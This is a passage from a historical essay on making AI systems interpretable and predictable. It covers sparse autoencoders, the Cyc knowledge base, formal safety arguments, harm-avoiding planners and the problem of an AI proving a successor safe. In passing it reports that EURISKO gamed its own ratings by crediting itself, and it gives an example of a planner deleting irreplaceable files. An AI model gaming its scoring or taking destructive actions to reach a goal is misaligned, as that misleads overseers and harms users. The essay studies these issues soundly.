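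The same paper reported serious gaps. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The set of features also changed with the size of the autoencoder. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest autoencoder corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

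Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann, Michael Pearce and colleagues (2025) examined this last difficulty in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Canonical units would form one complete list of features that do not break down into simpler ones. They tested completeness by inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some merely replaced features the smaller one already had, but others improved its accuracy, so the smaller list was incomplete. To find out whether features break down, they trained another sparse autoencoder on the features themselves. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues advised researchers to choose an autoencoder size that suits the task.

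Two lists of atoms may differ even when they are the same length. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same data from the model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random numbers used to start training. The autoencoders had 131,000 features each but shared only about 30% of them. Each run therefore gives a different list of atoms for Llama 3, though each list may be useful. A logic-based system, by contrast, has a single list of atoms, written by its designers.

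It is also unclear how useful autoencoder features are. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting a property in a model's activity, such as whether a sentence is true, on 113 datasets. Detectors built on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simpler ones that read the raw activity. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind found the same when trying to detect harmful requests. The simple detector kept working on unfamiliar kinds of request, the one built on a few features did much worse, and the team decided to give such autoencoders lower priority. These results concern detecting properties that are already specified, so they are weaker evidence against using features to notice something nobody had thought to look for.

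Part of the trouble is that there is no agreed account of what it means for a model's feature to match a person's concept. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a forum post, compares current work on interpreting networks to throwing darts in the dark without knowing what the target is. It proposes asking when two agents with separate models of the world can agree on what a word refers to, which is the old question about Ann and Bob with a neural network replacing one of them. The hope is to calculate how far a network's concepts can stray from ours.

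Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the search altogether in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models in which nearly all the connections had to be zero, so that each unit could affect only a few others. They then looked for the smallest part of a model that could do a given task. One task was to close quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the part that does this, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. A person can read this mechanism almost as easily as a rule, and the team checked that the model depends on it by removing everything else, and then by removing only the mechanism. But models like these need at least a hundred times as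 much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the team could fully explain circuits only for tasks about as simple as this one.

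## 1984–2026: Cyc, the largest attempt

Doug Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to write down in logical sentences what every adult takes for granted, and to build a general intelligence on top of them. Patrick Hayes's committee for writing down everyday physics never met, but the Cyc group spent forty years on a larger version of the same task.

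Lenat began Cyc after his earlier programs had stopped producing interesting results. AM, his 1976 thesis project, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, then had nothing interesting left to do. Its successor, EURISKO, could also write new rules of thumb. One of these soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Every symbol in it was readable, but Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it. He had to watch it run to find that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

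EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of common sense. Programs without that stock also make ridiculous mistakes. He liked to tell how a medical program had diagnosed his rusty Chevy with measles, a story told in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023). The program had a rule about reddish spots but no rules about cars.

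### The plan and the price

A 1985 plan called for people to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and 30,000 by 1993, which Lenat's team estimated would take about 150 person-years. Cyc was then supposed to have enough knowledge to read English on its own, and eventually to run experiments to learn what nobody had written down. Lenat compared the hand-coding to priming a pump. The team soon decided to encode the knowledge that the articles assumed instead of the articles themselves, because an encyclopedia leaves out what its readers already know.

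Around 1990 Lenat expected the pump to be primed by 1995. In 2001 he forecast 100 million assertions (stored propositions) by 2007. Growth was much slower. Finney (2001) reported in the mailing-list post *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine* that Cyc had about half a million rules in 1994 and 1.4 million assertions in 2001. By 2021 Cycorp, the company that Lenat spun out of the consortium in 1995, was claiming "tens of millions of rules" in *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, gave the same order of magnitude in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) and put the labour at 2,000 person-years. The most precise totals come from a critical history by Yuxi Liu, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025): about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

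Two thousand person-years is roughly four million working hours, or eight minutes for each of the 30 million assertions. Lenat's team had earlier estimated 80 minutes for a single rule, including debugging. According to Lenat and Marcus, people checked every assertion by hand for correctness, generality and placement. Either most of the assertions are much simpler than the rules behind the earlier estimate, or many of the checks were quick.

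### From a wet horse to a rule

To decide what knowledge to add to Cyc, Cycorp's staff, who called themselves ontologists, read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus give the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." A reader knows at once that the horse's head is wet. If "head" is replaced with "roof", the reader knows that the barn's roof is wet. To interpret both sentences, Cyc needs the information that horses have heads, barns have roofs and barns don't have heads.

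The ontologist then generalised each fact as far as possible while keeping it normally true. "Different horses don't share a leg" became "different physical objects don't share physical parts". The project would have been infeasible without this step. Ten thousand kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs, too many for people to enter a separate fact for each, such as that a moose is not a mouse. Instead, the ontologists loaded the biologists' classification and added one rule, that any two groups are separate unless one is a subdivision of the other.

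Cyc's first notation resembled a table of slots for each concept. By the late 1980s the team had replaced it with a logical language called CycL. Here is a CycL rule, without the prefix that marks each constant:

(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince) (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))

This means "if something is a Canadian province, then it is a political subdivision of Canada". The symbols satisfy the rule of clear atoms about as well as symbols can. CycL also allows statements about other statements, including what somebody hopes, believes or fears, which ordinary first-order logic handles badly, so it can record what Ann's daughter does and does not know about her mother's aspirin.

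Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning by asking whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The rules are that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that someone who sees an event knows who did what, that the accomplishments of people one loves make one happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and uses resolution to derive a contradiction.

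Each step is sound, but the rules are only usually true, so Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument rather than a proof. They say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and the risk that a rule fails grows with length. If each of a hundred steps uses a new rule that holds 99 times in 100, and the exceptions are independent, the chance that no rule fails is only about 37%. The conclusion may still be true for some other reason, but the soundness of the steps no longer gives much reason to believe it.

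### Ten thousand contexts

A knowledge base this big is bound to contain contradictions, and in classical logic a single contradiction implies every statement. Cyc handles this mainly by dividing its assertions among contexts called microtheories. Jedi exist in the Star Wars microtheory but not in the real-world one, and the two assertions don't conflict. Lenat and Marcus put the number of named microtheories at about 10,000. Each has its own background assumptions, so an assertion in the 2023 context doesn't need to state the year.

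For the care robot, this would mean filing the two nurses' entries about Ann's prescription in separate contexts. Neither context would then contain both the entry and its denial, so reasoning within one could not use the contradiction to derive that Bob may have morphine. The robot still has to decide whether to give Ann a tablet, so somebody has to write a rule about which nurse to believe. Cyc has many such rules, which govern when a conclusion reached in one context may be used in another.

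Within a context, Cyc treats nearly everything as true by default and gathers arguments on both sides. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most people in Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc finds both arguments and prefers the one from the more specific fact, much as in Poole's proposal for ranking defaults. (Most people in Vitoria in fact speak Spanish at home, so the example from Lenat and Marcus also shows what a false premise can do.)

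This design removes most of the rigidity of conclusions, since a new fact can lead to a better argument. It also reduces the rigidity of parts, because a CycL sentence contributes only where its context applies. Contexts inherit from one another, in places through dozens of levels, so an engineer who understands a sentence still has to trace its context to find out where it applies. Even a trained ontologist could take several minutes to choose the right context for a new assertion.

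### The reasoners underneath

CycL is so expressive that no program can find every valid conclusion, and a general theorem prover is far too slow in practice. Cycorp therefore kept CycL as the official, readable level and added a second level beneath it, made of specialised reasoning modules with their own copies of the knowledge. Cyc had 20 such modules by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus.

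One module handles relations that chain together, such as location. To decide whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to reason from city to state to country and so on. The module works out all such pairs beforehand and looks up the answer in one step. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical equations. When Cyc gets a question, the most efficient module that can make progress runs first, the others then work on what remains if they can, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time. When Cyc was too slow on a new job, the team showed Cyc's reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided all those steps, and often turned the reply into another module.

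Cyc's general prover was meant to be a last resort. Lenat noticed that, over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team switched it off around 2013 or a little earlier, and Lenat wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

Whether the modules breach the rule against hidden internal machinery depends on how strictly one reads it. Loosemore banned active processes *inside* the atoms and propositions, and Cyc's modules are part of the engine. A module that only speeds up finding what the CycL sentences already imply does not change their meanings. The location module does only this, provided that its stored pairs stay up to date. If someone moves a medicine trolley and the module keeps an old pair, the readable level no longer matches the working level, which the robot acts on.

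Two other features of Cyc come closer to breaking Loosemore's rule. Former employees have said in online discussions that programmers facing a deadline sometimes wrote special algorithms to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc was deriving from general principles. If these unverified accounts are right, some of Cyc's knowledge was in program code, where nobody reading CycL would find it. The time limits matter even if every module is perfect. Cyc weighs only the arguments it has found, so if the module looking into Vitoria runs out of time, Cyc answers that Fred speaks Spanish. Cyc thus follows the rule as worded, but a reader of its sentences cannot always tell what they will produce together, which is what the rule was meant to prevent.

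### Bread, hunger and the blue sky

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, was among the few outsiders to question Cyc directly. He visited in 1994 with a prepared list of questions about everyday matters, and he and his hosts never really got to it, because the questions were so far beyond what Cyc could do. Finney, summarising Pratt's report, lists what Cyc had and lacked:

| In the knowledge base | Missing |
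|---|---|
| Bread is food | Bread is not a drink; food and drink are normally separate |
| Lack of food causes hunger; people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are connected |
| The relative sizes of the planets | Their actual sizes |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Finney had the impression that Cyc contained a fact only if somebody had typed it in. Few of the facts led to further conclusions. One general rule about food and drink would have covered bread, soup tins and everything else, and finding such rules was supposed to be the ontologists' main skill. Stanford Magazine later reported Pratt's view that Cyc's reasoning and knowledge fell short of what had been claimed for them.

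Pratt's visit was one short session with a system that had a small fraction of its later contents, so the result is weak evidence about the Cyc of 2023. The project could have responded by inviting Pratt back, but Finney found no sign that it had invited any outside assessor in the following seven years.

Cycorp pointed instead to a July 1998 test in which the Pentagon gave Cyc and about a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of specialised data to encode and then asked complicated strategic questions. By Cycorp's account, Cyc scored more than all the others combined. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's visit, because Cycorp's staff practised encoding data and answering questions about it every day, whereas Pratt had asked about things that nobody had encoded for the occasion.

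### Three systems sit a chemistry examination

Project Halo, which reported in 2004, gave Cyc its best-documented test. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, hired three teams: Cycorp, the German firm Ontoprise, and a group led by SRI. Each had four months to encode 70 pages of introductory college-level chemistry. Vulcan then locked the systems on identical servers and released 100 new questions, half multiple choice and half requiring written answers. The teams translated the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations added no information. Three chemistry professors marked 168 separate parts, giving one mark for a correct answer and another for a good explanation.

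Vulcan had set a high standard to expose weaknesses, and all three systems did better than it expected. Most of the professors gave each system more than 40% for correctness. A score of 40% corresponds to about 3 on the examination's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. This was a success for readable symbols and explicit inference, because the questions were new and the systems had to work out their answers.

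Cyc came slightly behind the other two overall. It scored a little over 50% on multiple choice, against about 70% for the others, partly because it sometimes could not narrow the options to one and the markers gave nothing for two letters. It did slightly better than its rivals on the detailed calculations. The last 25 questions went beyond the syllabus and required some common sense. The organisers expected Cyc's extra knowledge to help there, but SRI's system clearly won that part. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others', but the team could not show any measurable benefit from it.

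Cyc's size made it slow. After all three teams had repaired and improved their systems, Ontoprise's finished the examination in 9 minutes, SRI's in 30 minutes and Cyc in about 27 hours.

Cyc's explanations also went badly, although explanation is supposed to be the great strength of logic-based systems. Cyc gave one for every question it got right, and the professors rarely found a mistake in them. But some ran to more than 16 pages, with so much arithmetic that the chemistry was hard to find. SRI's explanations scored best because people had written a template for each rule, specifying what to mention. A list of every inference lets an auditor check an answer, but it is a poor way to show a chemist why the answer is right.

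All three systems failed to explain the difference between the 3 in HNO₃ and a 3 written in front of the formula, a question most students would find easy. The systems contained the relevant facts about chemical formulas, but no one had thought to write a procedure for comparing two things and stating how they differ.

Halo tested chemistry for a few months, and Cycorp used only part of Cyc, so the result is weak evidence about everyday reasoning. Later evidence is thinner. In 2015 Marcus himself wrote, with Ernest Davis, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc and that outsiders could hardly tell what it had achieved. Cycorp's customers mostly bought something closer to an expert system. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lucid, a new company marketing Cyc, was working with the Cleveland Clinic so that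 doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and get a list of patients with the reasoning for each. Lenat later claimed that the clinic's work had needed about 120,000 new assertions and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used for it were already there. That would be the kind of reuse that was not found in Halo, but the 95% figure comes from Cycorp itself.

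### What Cyc could offer a chatbot

By 2023 language models could hold a conversation about almost anything, which Cyc could not. Lenat and Marcus conceded this and asked what Cyc had that the models lacked. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have, including explaining its answers down to the source of each premise, withdrawing beliefs when new facts arrive, weighing arguments on both sides, and knowing what it doesn't know. Their examples of failure, such as a chatbot that could not say whether Romeo dies in the play, come from models that are several generations old by 2026. Their point about sources holds up better, because Cyc can show which stored sentences it used and who entered them, while a language model explains its reasons by generating more text.

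They proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements, or generate millions of common-sense statements for the model to train on that are too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. A statement would be suspect if the model produced it but Cyc found no argument for it, or if Cyc deduced it but no human text resembled it.

Lenat and Marcus also wanted the model to translate English into CycL. They asked GPT-3, an early model, to translate a question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain day. The formula looked right at first glance, but it had the date touching the object, used several wrong predicates and left out "you". Anyone who reads CycL can see these mistakes, which is an argument for using a readable language even when a neural network writes the formulas. Lenat and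 Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts and that the corrections could train the model.

This was a major change in Lenat's view. Lenat (1995) had given sentences such as "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box" as proof that a machine needs common sense to understand English, and had denied that word statistics could determine their meaning. Language models, which learn from text, now routinely interpret such sentences. In 2023, Lenat was turning to a neural network for the step Cyc still needed to learn by reading, which he had once hoped hand-entered knowledge would provide.

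### After Lenat

Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on that paper. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus recalled that he and Lenat had also drafted nearly 40,000 words on what Cyc's makers had learned from it, including why it sometimes failed, but had never finished the draft. Marcus thought Cyc's biggest problem from an academic point of view was that it is proprietary.

Cycorp has never made the full Cyc knowledge base public. In 2001 it released a subset called OpenCyc, which it stopped updating in 2012 and withdrew in 2017, saying that the fragment caused confusion. Archived copies survive. A larger version for researchers closed around 2019. Cycorp continued after its founder's death as a small private company that builds custom systems for businesses. At the end of Liu's history, Cyc still shows no sign of learning by itself, nine years after Lenat called it essentially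 done.

Liu concludes that Cyc failed, which is plainly right when judged against Lenat's goal of a general intelligence that learns by reading. The causes of the failure are harder to separate because nobody has run the same project under different rules.

Cyc is slow because of its logical design. Truth-preserving inference in a language as rich as English was bound to be slow, and more programmers could not have changed that. Cycorp gave up on general inference and wrote 1,100 special cases instead, much as McDermott had predicted in his critique.

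The gaps that Pratt found came from hand entry. The four rules do not require people to write the sentences, but in 1994 only people could do so reliably. More money would have been of limited help. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the entries became less coherent and the chains of command longer. Funding also pulled the work off course, and Lenat estimated in 2005 that perhaps half of the money moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. Still, the company was profitable and debt-free for decades, which few AI projects of its age can match.

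The evidence is so poor because of Cycorp's secrecy, which probably also kept outsiders from finding errors and building better tools. But Cycorp's own staff had full access, so secrecy can't explain why Cyc never learned to read.

That last failure may come from the rule of clear atoms. A translator into CycL has to choose one exact symbol and one context for every word, and much of what people write is vague, ironic or only half said. Liu suspects that a good deal of it has no such translation. Alternatively, it may have one and the translators of the time were too weak to find it, in which case better language models could still do the job. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) are among those who still want a broad, general-purpose knowledge resource in the spirit of Cyc, as described in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*. The group includes Michael Witbrock,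 who spent years at Cycorp, and Vladimir Lifschitz, who gave STRIPS its formal meaning.

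## 1994–2026: The argument that logical systems are more predictable

Cyc never became a general intelligence, but there is another reason to build machines out of logic. A hospital or a railway might accept a less capable machine if engineers could tell beforehand what it would do. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarised the case in 2013 in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. It comes down to five steps:

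1. People can read what the system knows, because its designers wrote the knowledge down as logical statements.
2. The logic gives each statement an exact meaning.
3. People can inspect every inference from those statements.
4. Engineers can prove theorems about the system, because its statements and rules are mathematical objects.
5. Engineers can therefore foresee its behaviour, even in situations that nobody has tested.

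Muehlhauser drew on older writers for most of this. Galliers argued in 1988 that a theory written as axioms is "open to examination", so its author can find out which parts are inconsistent or behave unexpectedly. Galliers thought that in an ordinary program such properties belong to the system as a whole, and nobody can investigate what one part contributes. Whitby (1996) held that the safety problems of search programs and knowledge-based systems "are as nothing" beside those of neural networks, which people can test on many cases without knowing exactly how they work. Fox (1993) pointed out that engineers in other fields can predict how a design will fail before they build it, and he hoped that formal specification languages could let AI designers do the same.

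The fourth step is the strongest. In the forum thread *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a reader discussing the post illustrated it with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Quicksort picks an item, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and does the same to each part. A random list of a million items takes about 25 million comparisons, and a tester who tried a thousand random lists would find it reliably fast. But for some arrangements the simplest version needs about 500 billion comparisons, and an attacker who reads the code can construct one. Another reader objected that competent testers would try such lists too, but they would do so mainly because somebody once analysed how quicksort works. Engineers have used this kind of analysis to prove properties of flight control systems, pacemakers, compilers and the cores of operating systems, and many hardware makers took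 up the method after a faulty division circuit cost Intel $500 million.

The second and fifth steps are weaker. The logic fixes how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of their symbols, but it leaves open whether "ann" stands for Ann or Bob. On foreseeing behaviour, Fox himself warned that a proof is only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions the system will meet, and that no one can list all the conditions of an open environment. Large projects have mostly proved things about selected parts. Formal methods covered about a tenth of IBM's CICS software, a project that people often cite as a major success.

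### From 200 rules to 100,000

Muehlhauser added three caveats. One was that a system's transparency may depend on the quality of the interface for inspecting it. Project Halo had already provided some evidence of this, since SRI's chemistry explanations beat Cyc's because people had written templates for SRI's. Another was that the label "logic-based" may not predict transparency very well, because engineers can write the same probabilistic model of the world as logical rules or as a Bayesian network.

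The most serious caveat concerns size. A logical system with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but Muehlhauser doubted that this holds for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. One can at least query the network for the probability of some statement X. A reader replied that this works only if the network has a node for X and one knows which it is, whereas one can always ask what the rules imply about X. That is correct in principle, but with 100,000 rules in first-order logic, the search for an answer may never finish.

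The best-known evidence on large rule bases comes from XCON, a program that the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used from 1980 to check customers' orders and work out which parts each machine needed. Its knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each of which could be read on its own. Elliot Soloway and two colleagues reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules, that roughly half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week, and that the program was becoming harder to change.

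Much of this rewriting must have come from DEC's new products, which would have forced changes on any system, so the turnover does not show that people misread the rules. It also isn't evidence against sound inference, because XCON's rules were instructions for building a configuration. But the growing difficulty of making changes is evidence against Galliers's hope that people could investigate each part by itself, because a rule's effect depended on which other rules might act before or after it.

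Another reader in the thread warned that names and comments can mislead reviewers by priming them to see what code is supposed to do. A function may at first compute one thing correctly and later take on two more jobs, one of which fails once in ten thousand runs, while its name still describes only the first. This is McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics applied to safety inspection, and it holds for a predicate called MayGive as much as for a function.

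### A planner that refuses

If designers can guarantee a few important properties of a system, nobody has to read all its rules. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to build such guarantees into a planner similar to STRIPS. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or allow one to come to harm. Their main example is a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

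They proposed a command, dont-disturb(C), where C is a condition. A plan satisfies the command if none of its actions makes C false in a case where C was true at the start. To protect files that have no backup, C is "f is on tape, or f is a file", for every f. Deleting f makes the second half false, so the planner may delete f only if it is on tape.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each protected condition. If they might conflict, it can respond in four ways:

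- Disavow: the effect was already the case at the start, so the action would change nothing.
- Confront: the harm happens only under some circumstance, and the planner makes sure that the circumstance doesn't arise. If polishing the corridor wakes Ann only when her door is open, the care robot plans to close the door first.
- Evade: the planner makes another part of the condition true, for instance by copying the file to tape.
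- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Suppose the planner could free space by deleting paper.tex, which has no backup. It cannot disavow the effect because the file exists, and it cannot confront the effect because deletion removes a file under all circumstances. It must either copy the file to tape or leave it in place. If there is no safe way to free the space, the planner must refuse the order.

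A weaker command, restore(C), lets the planner break a condition as long as it makes the condition true again by the end. For example, a program may unpack files to search them and then pack them again. The planner ranks protected conditions above the user's goal, and that goal above restoring conditions it has broken.

Weld and Etzioni chose this narrow language because the alternatives were too slow. A utility function might force the planner to compare every possible plan, and proving in a general logic of time that each action is harmless would be intractable. Comparing an action with a condition takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the length of the condition.

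Dont-disturb commands also cannot contradict one another, because a planner that does nothing satisfies all of them. A robot can obey both "do not close an open window" and "do not open a closed one" by leaving the windows alone, but it cannot obey both "keep every window open" and "keep every window closed."

The guarantee limits what the system will do, whatever its goal and however it searches, and engineers know the limit before they run it. But the guarantee depends on three assumptions that Weld and Etzioni took from classical planning: the planner knows the initial state completely and correctly, nothing else changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. For example, if a technician reuses the backup tape an hour before the program deletes paper.tex, the second assumption fails, and the program destroys the only copy while still obeying its command.

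The commands also cover only the machine's own actions. Asimov's law forbids harm through inaction as well, and Weld and Etzioni expected trouble from formalising that part. A program required to prevent every harm might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers. They also asked how an agent should treat resources it has to use up, such as the eggs in an omelette, and left the question open.

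### Acting only on a proof of permission

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed a stricter rule than that of Weld and Etzioni, whose planner may do anything that its commands do not rule out. Under the stricter rule, a robot may act only if it can prove, from an ethical code that people have chosen, that the action is permissible. If its automatic methods cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends the action and people decide.

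Logicians represent obligations with deontic logic, which adds an operator for "it ought to be that" to ordinary logic. The standard version has axioms such as "if P ought to be, then it is not the case that its opposite ought to be". It has no way to represent agents, so Bringsjord and colleagues used a newer logic that can express "robot 1 sees to it that P" and "robot 1 ought to see to it that P".

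Their example is an intensive care unit with two robots and two patients. Patient 1 is on life support and recovering. Patient 2 is in severe pain and needs a very expensive drug. Robot 1 could end patient 1's life support so that five other people can receive the organs, and robot 2 could delay patient 2's drug to save money. There are four candidate codes:

- J: robot 1 ought to end the life support.
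- O: robot 2 ought not to delay the drug.
- J*: everything in J, and robot 2 ought to delay the drug.
- O*: everything in O, and robot 1 ought not to end the life support.

The designers rank the outcome in which patient 1 stays on life support and patient 2 gets the drug as best. Delaying the drug alone is bad, ending life support alone is worse, and doing both is worst. They also assume that the robots carry out their obligations. (In the formal version this applies only to "stringent" obligations, and the proofs treat the robots' obligations as stringent.) They then check whether the best outcome provably follows from each code.

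| Code in force | Life support continues | Patient 2 gets the drug | Best outcome provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | no | not settled | no |
| O | not settled | yes | no |
| J* | no | no | no |
| O* | yes | yes | yes |

Under O*, robot 1 ought not to end the life support. O also holds under O*, so robot 2 ought not to delay the drug. Since both robots do what they ought to do, the best outcome follows. O alone does not constrain robot 1, so the best outcome is possible but cannot be proved. The people in charge therefore choose O*.

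The example shows how proof can help people choose rules, because O looks humane but the failed proof reveals its gap. It does not establish that a real robot will behave well, because it relies on the assumption that robots carry out their obligations. To justify that assumption, engineers would have to prove that the robot's code waits for a proof before it acts, which is possible but is a separate and harder job. They would also need someone to supply correct facts about who is on life support.

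The care robot's designers had to choose what it should do when neither MayGive(aspirin, bob) nor its denial follows. Requiring a proof of permission settles this, because without a proof the robot does not give the drug. The requirement also makes an interrupted search safer, because a robot that runs out of time does nothing. But if robot 2 cannot finish its proof and waits for a person to review the case, it delays patient 2's drug, which is one of the two acts the code was meant to prevent.

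Bringsjord and colleagues discussed a deeper problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. It arises when somebody has already failed in a duty. Take four statements that could easily be true together:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient beforehand.
3. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
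4. Jones does not operate.

In standard deontic logic, "ought" can be applied separately to each part of an "if … then" statement, so statement 2 implies that if Jones ought to operate, he ought to tell the patient. Together with statement 1, this implies that he ought to tell the patient, but statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The axiom about opposites rules out both obligations holding at once, so the logic derives a contradiction from an ordinary lapse at a hospital.

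In a logic with explosion, any contradiction would let a robot that acts only on proofs of permission prove that everything is permitted. A single lapse by a surgeon, correctly recorded, would disable the safeguard. Other deontic logics can handle such cases, and the team was working on adapting them.

They also acknowledged that richer ethical codes need richer logics, in which proofs are slower to find. Even Asimov's first law required a more expressive logic than the one in the example. But they expected a hospital robot to need no more than about four million formulas, and thought provers could already handle that many fast enough. They said the method works only where people can state their ethical principles clearly, and advised against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can.

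Finally, they insisted on proofs in a style that people use, making suppositions and later dropping them, because they thought almost no one could follow resolution proofs. That supports the third step of the argument, though they recommended Vampire, a resolution-based prover, for finding proofs quickly.

### Trusting a successor

A capable machine might one day write a better version of itself or design its replacement. If it acts only on proofs, it must first prove that the replacement will be safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to such proofs in a draft that Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" refers to a design that approves successors similar to itself, generation after generation, as a tile repeats across a floor.

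Suppose the care robot considers building robot B. Both reason in the same logic, T, which includes basic arithmetic. B will give somebody a drug only after proving in T that the drug is safe. The care robot cannot check all of B's future decisions in advance, and if it could, B would be no cleverer than the care robot. So it has to argue in general that whatever B gives is safe, because B gives a drug only if T proves the drug is safe, and whatever T proves is true.

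The second clause of that argument is the trouble. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P", then T can already prove P. Let P be any statement, say that it is safe to give Bob morphine, and write □P for "T proves P". Assume that T contains the statement of trust, □P → P. The derivation uses three facts about provability. If T proves something, T also proves that it does. If T proves X → Y and proves X, it proves Y, and T can prove this about itself. And T can prove that □X implies □□X. A standard technique of self-reference also supplies a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then P". Then T can reason as follows:

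1. L → (□L → P), from the way L is built.
2. □L → □(□L → P), because step 1 is itself provable.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), by splitting the provable "if … then" in step 2.
4. □L → □□L, by the third fact.
5. □L → □P, from steps 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from step 5 and the statement of trust.
7. L, because step 6 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
8. □L, because T has just proved L.
9. P, from steps 6 and 8.

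The nine steps use no facts about Bob or morphine, so if T included the general principle that whatever it proves is true, they would prove every statement, true or false. A consistent logic therefore cannot include this principle, which the old robot needs to approve B.

The care robot could build a weaker successor. Let T1 be T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, let T2 be T1 plus the same axiom about T1, and so on. A robot that uses T10 can approve one that uses T9, but each robot can prove less than its maker, and after ten generations none of the added axioms are left.

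Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round this. One adds to the logic a number k without settling whether k is above zero. If k is above zero, a proof of P justifies P with k reduced by one. Each act of trust lowers k by one, but k can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors can be arbitrarily long. It is unclear what k would stand for among a robot's beliefs about a care home. Another of their systems can trust equally strong successors indefinitely, but it also implies that standard set theory contains a contradiction, which is an odd claim to build into a machine valued for sound reasoning.

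The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed another approach in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He replaced provability with a weaker notion of what a system may assert, and let the successor think but not act. The original machine could then use its successor's conclusions while keeping control of all actions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, also become inconsistent once agents can reflect on their own reasoning in this way, and offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

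The most active approach gives up certainty. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent may be highly confident in its own reasoning without this letting it prove everything. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch tiling theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. Its first theorem assumes that the world rewards an agent only for its outward behaviour. For any plan in which the agent rewrites itself, another plan with the same behaviour and no rewriting then scores just as well, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For agents that make decisions one at a time, the paper also has to assume that an agent's separate decisions never work against each other. It calls this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and looks for better ones.

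The July 2026 paper *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* proposes judging a successor by its behaviour in simulations of limited length instead of by proof, because no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary change to a program is an improvement. As with other kinds of testing, the successor may misbehave after the simulation ends.

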